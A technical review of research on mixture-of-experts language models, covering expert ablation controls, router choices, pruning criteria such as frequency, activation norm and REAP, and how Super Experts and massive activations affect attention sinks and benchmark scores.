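All of these tests need a comparison with other experts, because removing almost any set can do some damage, even if the set has no special link to the function being tested. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, blocked sets of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer. Blocking the set most associated with Arabic raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats. This was above their threshold of 0.64 nats, which was the mean effect of blocking about ten random sets of the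 same size, plus two standard deviations.

Salomone and colleagues also required the damage to other languages or skills to be at most a third of the damage to the target language or skill. They fixed the sets and the criteria before running the tests, so they could not choose criteria to fit the results. Three of the six sets passed on the raw estimates, but only the Arabic set passed once they allowed for statistical uncertainty.

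One random set of experts is not enough as a control, because results can vary widely between sets. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed three random halves of OLMoE's experts, perplexity was 103, 787 and 1,551. The control experts must also have a chance of affecting the output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocking a random expert had no effect, but a layer in that model has more than a thousand experts, so the router had probably not selected the random one for the prompt.

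A better control matches the experts' usual activity. Athmaram and colleagues compared their religion experts with others that the router selects equally often, and with others whose outputs are equally large. Religious words were 3.7 times as likely with the religion experts as with the first control, and 6.6 times as likely as with the second. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) instead deactivated experts that its method had identified for a different question. This disrupted answers only 2% to 3% more often than deactivating random experts. Deactivating the experts identified for the question being asked had a much larger effect, which was therefore mostly specific to that question.

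### Routes the router did not take

Removing a selected expert doesn't reveal whether another would have been a better choice. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this by running sets of experts that the router had passed over. They had four models solve problems and kept one correct solution per problem. For each token of a solution, they did the following at a single layer:

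1. They took the 32 experts with the highest router scores. (In gpt-oss-20b this is the whole layer.)
2. They drew 32 alternative sets from this pool by adding random noise to the scores and applying top-k selection. Each set was as large as the router's own, so it needed the same amount of computation.
3. They recomputed the routing weights for each set, ran the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next in the solution.

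They then classed a token as confident if its average probability under the alternative sets was above 0.9, fragile if it was 0.5 or lower, and ambiguous in between. The main test used the last layer and 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Model and group of tokens | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
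|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fragile | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fragile | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE, fragile | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

In Qwen3, at least one alternative set of experts beat the router's set on about 59% of all tokens. The best alternative made a negligible difference on confident tokens but raised the probability by 20 percentage points on average on fragile ones. The gain on fragile tokens was smaller in the first layer (11 points) and a middle layer (13 points). In the last layer, it was about 19 points on problems from HMMT and AIME, a similar competition, with ten solutions each, and 21 points on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

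On fragile tokens, the router's set was about as good as a typical set drawn from the high-scoring experts, so these results don't mean that the router chooses especially badly there. Its set's probability stayed close to the average of the alternatives. In Qwen3's last layer, the router's set ranked first among the 33 sets for 0.8% of fragile tokens and in the top ten for 37%, compared with 3% and 30% expected by chance.

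Part of the 20-point gain also comes from hindsight. Suppose the model could equally well write "so" or "thus", and the router's set gives each a probability of 40%. Some alternative sets shift 20 points from "thus" to "so", and others do the reverse. Whichever word the solution contains, some set gives it 60%, although none of the sets is better than the router's. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the token in the solution was chosen by chance. Scoring each set on several possible continuations would help separate luck from better routing.

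There is nevertheless a good reason to expect some poor choices. In a model that rescales the selected weights, the effect of a selected expert's score sⱼ on the loss L is

∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇L · (Eⱼ(x) − y),

where y is the layer's output and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training therefore raises the score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. For an unselected expert the derivative is zero, because the model never computes its output. In OLMoE, whose softmax covers all the experts, an unselected expert's score does affect the other weights, but the derivative still contains no information about what that expert would have output. Load balancing can make the router try neglected experts more often, but it uses only counts and probabilities, so it can't identify the set that would have predicted a particular token better.

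### Changing only the last router

To test whether better routing could improve answers, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, which holds less than 0.001% of each model's parameters. They trained on about 2,200 correct MATH solutions per model, using only tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90%. When the best sampled set of experts beat the router's current set, training raised the scores of experts found only in the sampled set and lowered the scores of those found only in the current set. The finished model used ordinary top-k selection, without searching over sets of experts.

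Yoon and colleagues tested both models on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The updated models did slightly better at most values of K, and the 95% confidence bands did not overlap over part of the range. They conclude that some errors on hard tokens come from routing rather than from a lack of suitable experts.

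The improvement is evidence that the existing experts can do better, but it doesn't show that better selection was the cause. The last router also sets the routing weights, and changing those could have helped on its own. Li improved OLMoE's predictions by training a small network to reweight the last layer's selected experts without changing the selection. The comparison was only with the original models, so extra training on correct solutions might have helped in some other way. The confidence bands account for chance variation between attempts, but not for the choice of the 90 problems.

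The updated router did better on some measures and worse on others. On solutions written by the original model, it chose the best set of experts for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability the updated model gave those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best alternative widened from 19.2 to 21.9 percentage points. The fragile group changed slightly, because its definition depends on the sampled sets. When the updated model wrote its own solutions, 8.2% of the tokens were fragile, compared with 9.8%.

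An expert's selection is therefore weak evidence that it suits a token better than other high-scoring experts do. On most tokens, many other sets of experts would have worked almost as well, and on the hardest tokens the router's set was about average. The router's scores may still separate good experts from bad ones, because the alternatives in Qwen3 came from the top quarter of experts by score, and those further down may be much worse. A selected expert is probably adequate for the token, but only intervention can show whether it is the best available or needed at all.

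## Does a heavily used expert matter more?

Engmann and colleagues tested whether statistics such as the utilisation rate predict the effect of removing an expert, and found none that did so reliably for individual tokens. Yet studies of permanent pruning repeatedly find that some statistics are better than others for choosing which experts to delete. Much of the apparent conflict arises because an expert's importance to one token is not the same as its importance to a whole corpus.

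### The three-model audit

Engmann and colleagues examined OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on Wikipedia text, using four statistics for each expert. Two of these describe routing: the utilisation rate and the mean routing weight. The other two describe the expert's output: the activation norm, which measures its size, and the activation standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. They computed all four over the whole corpus in advance. Then, for each combination of statistic, layer and model, they did the following at 200 token positions:

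1. They ranked the experts that the router had selected for the token by the statistic.
2. They set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero and recorded how much the model's loss on the next token rose.
3. They did the same with the lowest-ranked expert instead, and subtracted this second increase from the first.

If a high value of the statistic indicates an important expert, the difference should be positive on average. With five layers in each model, there were 60 combinations, or cells.

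They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Because 60 tests will produce some low p-values by chance, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the 20 tests on each model, which gives 0.0025. They also required the Wilcoxon test to agree, since it uses the ranks of the differences and is therefore less sensitive to a few extreme tokens. None of the 60 cells met both conditions.

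To check that their method could detect an effect, they repeated it with each expert's routing weight on the token itself instead of a corpus-wide average. This control reached the corrected significance threshold only in OLMoE's last layer, where d was 0.231 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013 on the main test).

The margin between this success and the largest failure is thin. In Qwen's last layer, the activation standard deviation had d = 0.222, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.36. It passed the corrected main test too, but Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, which also misses the control's own corrected threshold of 0.01. If the Wilcoxon test must meet the corrected threshold, both results fail, and if 0.05 is enough, both pass. (The abstract by Engmann and colleagues on the conference website puts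 all 60 effects below 0.17, but the Qwen effect is larger than that.)

The control also doesn't show that the method could detect small effects. With 200 tokens, a true effect would have to be about 0.27 to pass the corrected main test four times out of five. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide and that they have not shown the effects to be exactly zero.

d can be small even when the statistic never ranks two experts in the wrong order. Suppose that on 95 tokens out of 100 it makes no difference which expert is removed, and that on the other five, removing the higher-ranked expert raises the loss by 2 nats more than removing the lower-ranked one. The mean difference is 0.1 nats and the standard deviation is 0.44, so d is only 0.23. Real loss changes are similarly uneven, with most close to zero and a few very large.

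The results look different when the cells are considered together instead of tested one at a time. The table summarises the 15 cells for each statistic.

| Statistic | Range of d | Cells with positive d | Mean d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | −0.131 to 0.163 | 10 of 15 | 0.03 |
| Mean routing weight | −0.095 to 0.129 | 8 of 15 | 0.01 |
| Activation norm | −0.095 to 0.157 | 14 of 15 | 0.06 |
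| Activation standard deviation | −0.098 to 0.222 | 12 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Routing weight on the token itself (control) | −0.114 to 0.231 | 13 of 15 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as one would expect if there were no effect. That description fits the mean routing weight but not the activation norm, which was positive in all but one cell. If the cells were independent, chance would produce at least 14 positive results out of 15 about once in 2,000 tries. The cells may not be independent, and a pattern found after the fact needs a new test. Still, the figures suggest that the size of an expert's output carries a little information about its importance to a token, nearly as much on average as the control. The two routing averages seem to carry less or none.

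### Why most removals do little harm

Engmann and colleagues attribute the weak effects to redundancy. The table gives more results from the experiment described earlier, in which they removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight selected experts, starting with the most heavily weighted. Each figure is the average increase in loss, in nats, over 500 tokens. Layers are numbered from 0 to 15.

| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
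|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In layer 7, removing seven experts did no more damage than removing four. The token's hidden state still passes through the layer along the residual stream, and later layers can make up for much of what is missing. The last layer has no later layers to compensate for it, which may be why its losses are larger, although the last layers of Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no comparable effect in the control.

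If removing seven experts has little effect, it can't matter much which one is removed first. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed on such models because almost any choice of experts to remove from the early layers is harmless, not because the methods identify dispensable experts.

This goes well beyond an experiment that changed one layer at one token. Predictions for some tokens can also get much worse even when the average change is near zero. In layer 9, removing seven experts raised the loss by at least 0.709 nats on one token in twenty, enough to roughly halve the probability of the correct next token. Small losses can also accumulate when experts are missing from every layer. In three trials, Cheng and colleagues zeroed a different random half of OLMoE's experts throughout the model, and perplexity rose from 11 to between 103 and 1,551. The loss increased by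 2.2 to 5 nats per token depending on which half they zeroed, so the choice of experts mattered a great deal.

### From one token to a whole corpus

The main difference between the audit and pruning is that the audit compared only experts that the router had already selected for the same token. Pruning removes an expert for all tokens, so the damage also depends on how many tokens use it. Ignoring substitutes, the average damage per token is

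(share of tokens that select the expert) × (average damage when selected).

Suppose the router selects expert A for 20% of tokens, and removing A raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of them. It selects B for 2% of tokens, and removing B raises the loss on those by 0.03 nats. On a token that uses both, B matters three times as much, so the utilisation rate ranks them wrongly for that token. But averaged over the whole corpus, removing A raises the loss by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 nats per token, and removing B raises it by only 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so the utilisation rate ranks them correctly for pruning. The audit tested whether an expert's utilisation rate predicts the loss increase on the tokens that use it. Even if it doesn't, the utilisation rate is still the other factor in the corpus-wide average.

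Pruning also makes the router replace the removed experts with others. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes tokens that keep all their original experts from those that lose some or all of them. After heavy pruning, few tokens keep them all. If half of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer were removed at random, a token would keep all eight of its experts in that layer only about 0.2% of the time. Pruning results therefore depend on how well the remaining experts substitute for the removed ones. The audit did not measure this because it zeroed an expert without replacing it.

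### Pruning by frequency alone

In practice, deleting the least-used experts can be worse than deleting experts at random. It would be close to the best strategy if the average damage per selection were about the same for all experts. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the chat version of Mixtral. The table gives accuracy on 50 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. The intact model scored 60.7%.

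| How the experts to remove were chosen | 2 of 8 removed | 4 of 8 removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 53.0% | 45.1% |
| Lowest frequency | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Lowest total routing weight | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Smallest change in the layer's output | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Search using the pruned model's accuracy | 59.6% | 55.4% |

The last two methods remove experts and measure the effect. One tries every possible set of removals in a layer and compares the layer's output with the original. The other repeatedly prunes the whole model in different ways and keeps the versions that answer best. Both did clearly better than either router statistic. On a separate set of ten tasks with half the experts removed, frequency-based removal averaged 45.8%, about the same as random removal (44.9%).

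Mixtral is less redundant than the models in the audit, but Liu and colleagues also pruned the chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE, whose base version was in the audit. Removing 30 of the 60 experts in each layer at random cut average accuracy on five tasks from 54.4% to 8.9%. Removing experts by frequency kept the score on one task at 55.6%, but the other four fell to between 0% and 18%. The search found sets of experts that scored higher than the intact model on all five tasks. Part of that success comes from fitting the model to each task, since the search used training questions from the same tasks, and some of the drop in accuracy may be a failure to answer in the required format. The results still make it hard to argue that the experts in this model are interchangeable.

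The redundancy explanation fits a larger relative, Qwen2-57B-A14B, whose experts do seem nearly interchangeable. When Liu and colleagues removed 56 of the 64 experts in each layer, accuracy fell only from 71.9% to 62.1% if they chose the remaining eight at random, and to 64.5% if they kept the eight most used.

### Adding the size of the output

*Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to remove from Mixtral, including usage frequency, the range of vocabulary an expert processes and properties of its weights, outputs and gradients. Removing the experts with the smallest activation norms was among the best strategies, and worked better than removing the least-used experts. This norm is a total over all the tokens an expert receives, so it reflects both how often the expert is used and how large its outputs are.

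The intact base model had a perplexity of 7.44 on web text. Removing a quarter of the experts at once raised it to 8.56 when Jaiswal and colleagues chose them by activation norm, and to 12.74 when they chose at random. With half removed at once, the gap was much smaller, at 14.74 against 17.08. When they instead removed one expert per layer at a time and recomputed the norms after each round, perplexity with half removed was only 10.44, against 15.85 for random choices. A ranking from the intact model therefore becomes outdated as experts are removed, presumably because the remaining experts take on different tokens.

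The random results also vary a lot. At 12.5% removal there is only one round, so the one-go and step-by-step procedures should be identical, but random choices gave 11.25 under one label and 7.94 under the other. The difference probably comes from which experts were drawn, since removing certain experts, often called Super Experts, does far more damage than removing the rest.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, propose a criterion that deliberately ignores frequency. REAP stands for Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning, and its score for expert j is

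Sⱼ = (1/|Xⱼ|) Σ gⱼ(x)‖Eⱼ(x)‖,

where the sum runs over Xⱼ, the tokens for which the router selects the expert. This is the average size of the expert's weighted contribution when it is active. The reasoning starts from substitution. If expert i takes over from a deleted expert j, the direct error from the swap is at most gⱼ(x)(‖Eⱼ(x)‖ + ‖Eᵢ(x)‖). The substitute differs from token to token, but a small gⱼ(x)‖Eⱼ(x)‖ keeps one part of the bound low, and a small gⱼ(x) limits the other.

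Lasby and colleagues leave frequency out of REAP's score to protect experts that the router selects rarely but that contribute a lot when selected. Suppose expert A makes 200 contributions of length 0.1 and expert B makes ten of length 1. Pruning by frequency would remove B, whereas REAP would remove A. Which choice is better depends on how damage grows with the length of each removed contribution. If damage is proportional to length, the totals are 20 for A and 10 for B, so removing B does less damage, but if it is proportional to the square of length, the totals are 2 and 10, so removing A does less.

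They compared three criteria without further training after pruning. The table gives average scores on two sets of programming problems, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Intact | Share removed | Frequency | Activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 25% | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| | | 50% | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 25% | 0.550 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
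| | | 50% | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 25% | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| | | 50% | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 25% | 0.284 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| | | 50% | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

The criteria are interchangeable when a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts are removed, but not when the same share is removed from the two largest models. When half the experts are removed, switching from frequency to the activation norm provides between three quarters and nine tenths of the gain from switching to REAP, so most of the useful extra information is in the size of the output. Going from the activation norm to REAP both adds the routing weight and drops frequency, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributes.

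Frequency may do so badly partly because load balancing removes much of the difference in use between experts. But REAP didn't always score highest. On mathematics, Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed scored slightly higher with frequency (0.865) than with REAP (0.857), and on multiple-choice questions ERNIE-4.5-21B did better with the activation norm than with REAP. The comparison also doesn't show whether frequency was better or worse than removing experts at random, because it has no random baseline.

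An expert's importance under any of these criteria depends on the text researchers use to compute it. Lasby and colleagues used programming examples to choose the experts for the programming tests. When they used general web text instead, programming scores collapsed, in some cases to zero. Evidently, different experts matter most for web text and for code.

### Size is not the whole effect

The length of an expert's contribution doesn't show its direction. *TENP* (2026) points out that an expert that returned a copy of its input could have a large output, so its pruning score also accounts for how much the expert's output differs in direction from its input. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026) considers the normalisation step (RMSNorm) after the layer, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the next part of the model uses it. This rescaling cancels some changes to the stream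 but not others.

For example, suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) after the layer has added its output. If one expert contributed (0.6, 0.8), removing it leaves (2.4, 3.2), which points in the same direction, so rescaling removes almost all of the difference. If the expert instead contributed (−0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, removing it leaves (3.8, 3.4) and the direction changes. FN-Prune scores each expert by the average squared change after this rescaling, counting tokens that don't use the expert as zero. The score is therefore the expert's utilisation rate multiplied by its average squared change when selected, the same kind of product as in the example of A and B above.

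Li and Xu tested FN-Prune on OLMoE with Wikipedia text, the same model and kind of text used in part of the audit. When they removed half the experts, perplexity was 32.48 with FN-Prune and 49.14 with removal by frequency. The best of ten published methods, including REAP, reached 48.03, so REAP was at best slightly better than frequency in this test. The large improvement came from FN-Prune's score, which combines frequency with the effect on the next step. At 25% removal, FN-Prune did not have the lowest perplexity.

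The audit's data also suggest that the size of an expert's contribution matters for its average effect. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Engmann and colleagues compared the mean size of each expert's weighted contribution with a measure of how far that contribution reached the model's output scores. The rank correlation across the 60 experts was 0.08 in the first layer but between 0.28 and 0.39 in the four later layers they examined. This mean size, which is essentially REAP's score, was not among the four statistics in the audit's main test.

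These pruning results don't contradict the audit's finding about individual tokens, and Engmann and colleagues state that they have not shown that pruning by such statistics fails. A criterion can be useful for choosing which experts to delete across a corpus and still be poor at predicting which of eight experts a particular token needs. The results do count against the explanation that most selection criteria are interchangeable. In OLMoE, two ways of choosing half the experts gave perplexities of 32 and 49. The criteria are roughly interchangeable for light pruning in some models, and for heavy pruning in a few.

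### The router's first choice

Another way to measure use is to identify the expert with the largest routing weight on each token. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, report that in DeepSeekMoE, whose router selects six of 64 experts, the top-weighted expert closely approximates all six together. The cosine similarity between the hidden states produced by one expert and by six was as high as 0.95 in some layers (1 means identical directions). Using one expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5%.

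The similarity figure is weak evidence because both hidden states include the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1) and all six experts together add (0, −1). The top expert's output is the opposite of the full layer's, but the cosine similarity between the resulting hidden states, (10, 1) and (10, −1), is 0.98.

The small rise in perplexity is better evidence, although the chart shows the logarithm of perplexity. If the 5% refers to the logarithm, a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 11.2. But Chaudhari and colleagues did not compare the top expert with the other five, and any of those might have done nearly as well. In the audit, removing seven experts and leaving only the one with the smallest weight barely raised the average loss in OLMoE's early and middle layers. Li's *Beyond Routing* made that comparison in OLMoE and found that the top-weighted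 expert was the most useful on its own for only 17% of tokens, against 12.5% by chance.

An older experiment supports the router's ranking more directly. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers blocked the experts with the highest routing probabilities for each token, so that the router had to select lower-ranked ones. They tested a two-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose router selects seven of 63 routed experts, and a comparison model, whose router selects two of 16 larger experts. The two models predicted text equally well with no experts blocked, but blocking the top experts raised the loss more in the DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that its experts are harder to replace.

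This shows that the top experts as a group do something that the next-ranked experts can't fully do. It doesn't show that the first choice matters more than the fifth, because experts were blocked from the top down in every case. The ranking, like the audit's control, also comes from the router's probabilities on the token itself, not from how often the router uses an expert across a corpus.

The most heavily used expert in that model is its shared expert. Disabling it and letting the router select one more expert in its place raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83% rise in perplexity for the same amount of computation. Heavy use and importance clearly go together here, but the design explains both. The shared expert processed every token throughout training, so the other experts were never trained to work without it.

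## Can removing an expert also mislead about its function?

An expert can be indispensable even though the router rarely selects it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies Super Experts, the handful of experts whose removal ruins a model. Mathematics scores fall especially far, so anyone who tested only mathematics might take them for mathematics experts, when the model needs them for almost everything else too.

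### Three experts out of 6,144

Su and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B skip three of its 6,144 experts whenever the router selected them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Skipping three random experts instead gave an average of 8.71 over five draws, and skipping three random experts from the same layers gave 8.70.

Skipping ten selected experts in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lowered its average score on five tests of science, mathematics and programming from 75.64 to 1.81. With ten random experts skipped, the average was 75.53. On mathematics problems, the model without the selected experts repeated itself until it reached the length limit in nearly every answer. The result is hard to interpret because five of the ten selected experts are shared experts. A random draw of ten would rarely include even one, so the control doesn't show how much of the drop comes from losing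 shared experts.

Su and colleagues identify Super Experts by the size of their outputs, not by the effect of removing them. For each expert, they record the largest number in any of its output vectors. In Qwen, the three Super Experts reach 744, 540 and 430, and the next-highest expert reaches 63.5.

They don't report how often the router selects these experts. They plot only router scores, which are exceptionally high for the first token of a text and much more even across experts for later tokens. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) counted selections on online comments. In a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router selected the three experts 0.1 to 1.3 times as often as an average expert, or for roughly 0.6% to 8% of tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, it selected the two Super Experts they identified about three times as often as average, yet the model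 hardly needed them for the task tested. Selection rates would have been misleading in both models.

### From an extreme output to a change in attention

Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention. In an attention step, each token scores itself and the tokens before it, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. The token then receives a mix of the scored tokens' value vectors in those proportions. In Qwen, the chain of events is as follows, counting layers from 0:

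1. The router in layer 1 gives expert 68 a very high score on the first token. An unusually large weight inside the expert amplifies a strong neuron response, so one coordinate of the output becomes enormous.
2. The residual stream carries this number forward, and expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 increase it. It then stays about the same through nearly all the remaining layers. Such a number is called a massive activation.
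3. Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length. The massive activation dominates the first token's hidden state, so rescaling shrinks all its other coordinates almost to nothing. The token's value vector ends up very small, but later tokens still give it high attention scores.
4. Later tokens therefore direct most of their attention to the first token, which makes it an attention sink. Because its value vector is small, they receive little from it.

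A sink lets an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 4 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. The sink gets 95% of the attention and the others share 5%. If the sink's score falls to 0, the other three share 75%, and the head adds a blend of their information where it previously added almost none. This may happen in many heads at once, across many layers.

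Removing the three experts eliminated the massive activations in Qwen and reduced attention to the first token by around 90% or more. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran a narrower test, deleting only the extreme coordinate of expert 68's output, and only at the first three positions. This cut the sink's share of attention by two thirds from layer 3 onwards, while a random change of the same size shifted much less attention.

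Massive activations also occur in models without experts. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied them in LLaMA2-7B, which has a single feed-forward network per layer. Setting four of these activations to zero reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but fixing them at their averages over many texts left it at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on the massive activations being present, even if they don't vary with the text.

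It is less clear that losing the attention sinks ruins the answers, because removing a Super Expert also eliminates the massive activations and so can't show which loss does the harm. According to *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the two have distinct functions and occur together largely because of where current transformers place their normalisation steps. Massive activations act like extra fixed parameters for the whole model, while sinks adjust what individual attention heads contribute. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports an intervention that restores the sinks while the massive activations remain fully suppressed.

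The results for gpt-oss-20b fit an explanation based on attention. Each of the model's attention heads has a learned sink that can absorb attention without directing it to any token. When Aleksandrov and colleagues removed both Super Experts, attention to the first token fell from 12.5% to 1.1% in the layers they examined, and almost half of the lost attention went to the learned sink. The model's F1 score for labelling toxic comments was 0.63 before the removal and 0.66 after. In Qwen, which has no learned sink, removing the three experts reduced the score on the same task to that of a model that gives no labels. This comparison covers only one task, and the two models differ in many other ways.

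### Why mathematics scores fall so far

Su and colleagues single out mathematical reasoning as especially affected. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off. The last column shows the loss calculated after subtracting the score expected from guessing, which is about 25% for the four-option tests, 50% for BoolQ and zero for GSM8K.

| Test | Intact | Three experts removed | Share of score lost | Share lost above guessing |
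|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.61 | 42.38 | 53% | 53% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 59.63 | 39.31 | 34% | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88.72 | 70.73 | 20% | 46% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 77.82 | 56.03 | 28% | 41% |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 52.65 | 46.08 | 12% | 24% |
| ARC-easy (easier science questions) | 79.50 | 76.05 | 4% | 6% |

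Once guessing is taken into account, removing the expert lowered the score on HellaSwag, which doesn't test mathematics, slightly more than the score on GSM8K. Comparing GSM8K only with ARC-easy would misleadingly suggest that the expert specializes in mathematics.

The answer format also matters. In ARC-easy the model only has to prefer one of the given options, but in GSM8K it has to write out a solution, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a solution takes 20 steps and every step must be right, 99.5% accuracy per step gives a score of about 90%, while 95.8% gives about 42%. A general loss of less than four percentage points per step could therefore produce the whole drop in the GSM8K score.

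The results with thinking mode on support this explanation. In this mode, Qwen writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Removing the same three experts lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, from 61.62 to 18.69, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 43.90 to zero.

The massive activation also comes too early in the input to depend on the question. In these models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the first token's hidden state contains nothing about the problem that follows. In Qwen's chat format, the extreme output falls on the second token, which names the speaker's role and also precedes the problem. Aleksandrov and colleagues found it there in all 232 inputs they checked. Two requests with the same opening tokens therefore get the same massive activation,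 whatever their subject. The three experts also process some later tokens and could do something more specific there, but the massive activation can't be specific to mathematics.

This also explains why Su and colleagues found the same Super Experts in Qwen on every corpus they tried, including English web pages, Chinese exam questions, mathematics, code, and legal and medical text. The experts were also the same in four versions of the model from different stages of training.

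Other kinds of damage also commonly cause large losses in mathematics. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, used general text to choose a quarter of the experts in three models and replaced each with its average output. The models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their programming scores. Fragile answers only partly explain these losses, because the choice of experts also mattered. When Ali and colleagues used text from the same domain to choose which half of OLMoE's experts to remove, and let the router select substitutes, the model kept 97% of its GSM8K score.

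Removing the same experts in different ways can even change the pattern of damage. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two Super Experts. When Su and colleagues skipped them, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on MMLU and by 12 to 14 on common-sense tests such as PIQA and WinoGrande. Ali and colleagues made the router select substitutes instead, and compared the result with removing two random experts from the same layers. MMLU fell by only 2.5 points, while a group of five mostly common-sense tests fell by 14.7. The second result alone might suggest that these experts supply common sense but not knowledge. The studies' test settings may also have differed, but a profile that shifts this much is a poor basis for naming an expert's function. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cautiously treats such profiles as stress tests of a model, not as descriptions of what a component normally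 does.

Su and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that Super Experts help a model recognise where a text should end, which would explain the endless repetition. Their evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a model without separate experts, where the features most strongly associated with the corresponding weights respond to an end-of-text marker. But Sun and colleagues found that massive activations often occur on opening tokens and punctuation, so the features may only reflect where the activation appears. The repetition could instead result from disturbed attention.

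Ali and colleagues found no Super Experts in OLMoE or Moonlight. When they relaxed the criterion to allow for OLMoE's much smaller activations, one expert met it, but removing that expert lowered average accuracy by only 0.17 points more than removing a random expert from the same layer. The 95% confidence interval included zero.

### Separating a specific function from general support

Removing random experts is the minimum control, but it can't distinguish a mathematics expert from one that every task needs. Athmaram and colleagues matched their control experts by output size, which is impossible here because no other expert in Qwen has outputs close in size to those of these three. The random change of equal size that Aleksandrov and colleagues used is a reasonable substitute.

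Unrelated tasks provide a stronger test if they have the same form as the target task. Researchers who suspect a mathematics expert could compare written solutions with computer programs or translations of similar length, and multiple-choice mathematics with multiple-choice history. Removing the expert should harm mathematics more than the other subjects in both forms. Researchers could also look for other experts whose removal harms translation more than mathematics, which would show that the result is not simply due to mathematics being easier to disrupt. They could also compare the damage with that caused by removing components known to be shared. For example, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares the effects of removing language-specific, core and random parameters.

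A restoration test can check whether an expert's contribution needs to carry any information about the task. For Qwen, researchers could remove the three experts and restore the missing massive activation as a fixed number at the first token. If the GSM8K score recovered fully, the experts' contribution to mathematics would be the same constant for every problem. Sun and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, but it left the rest of the network intact.

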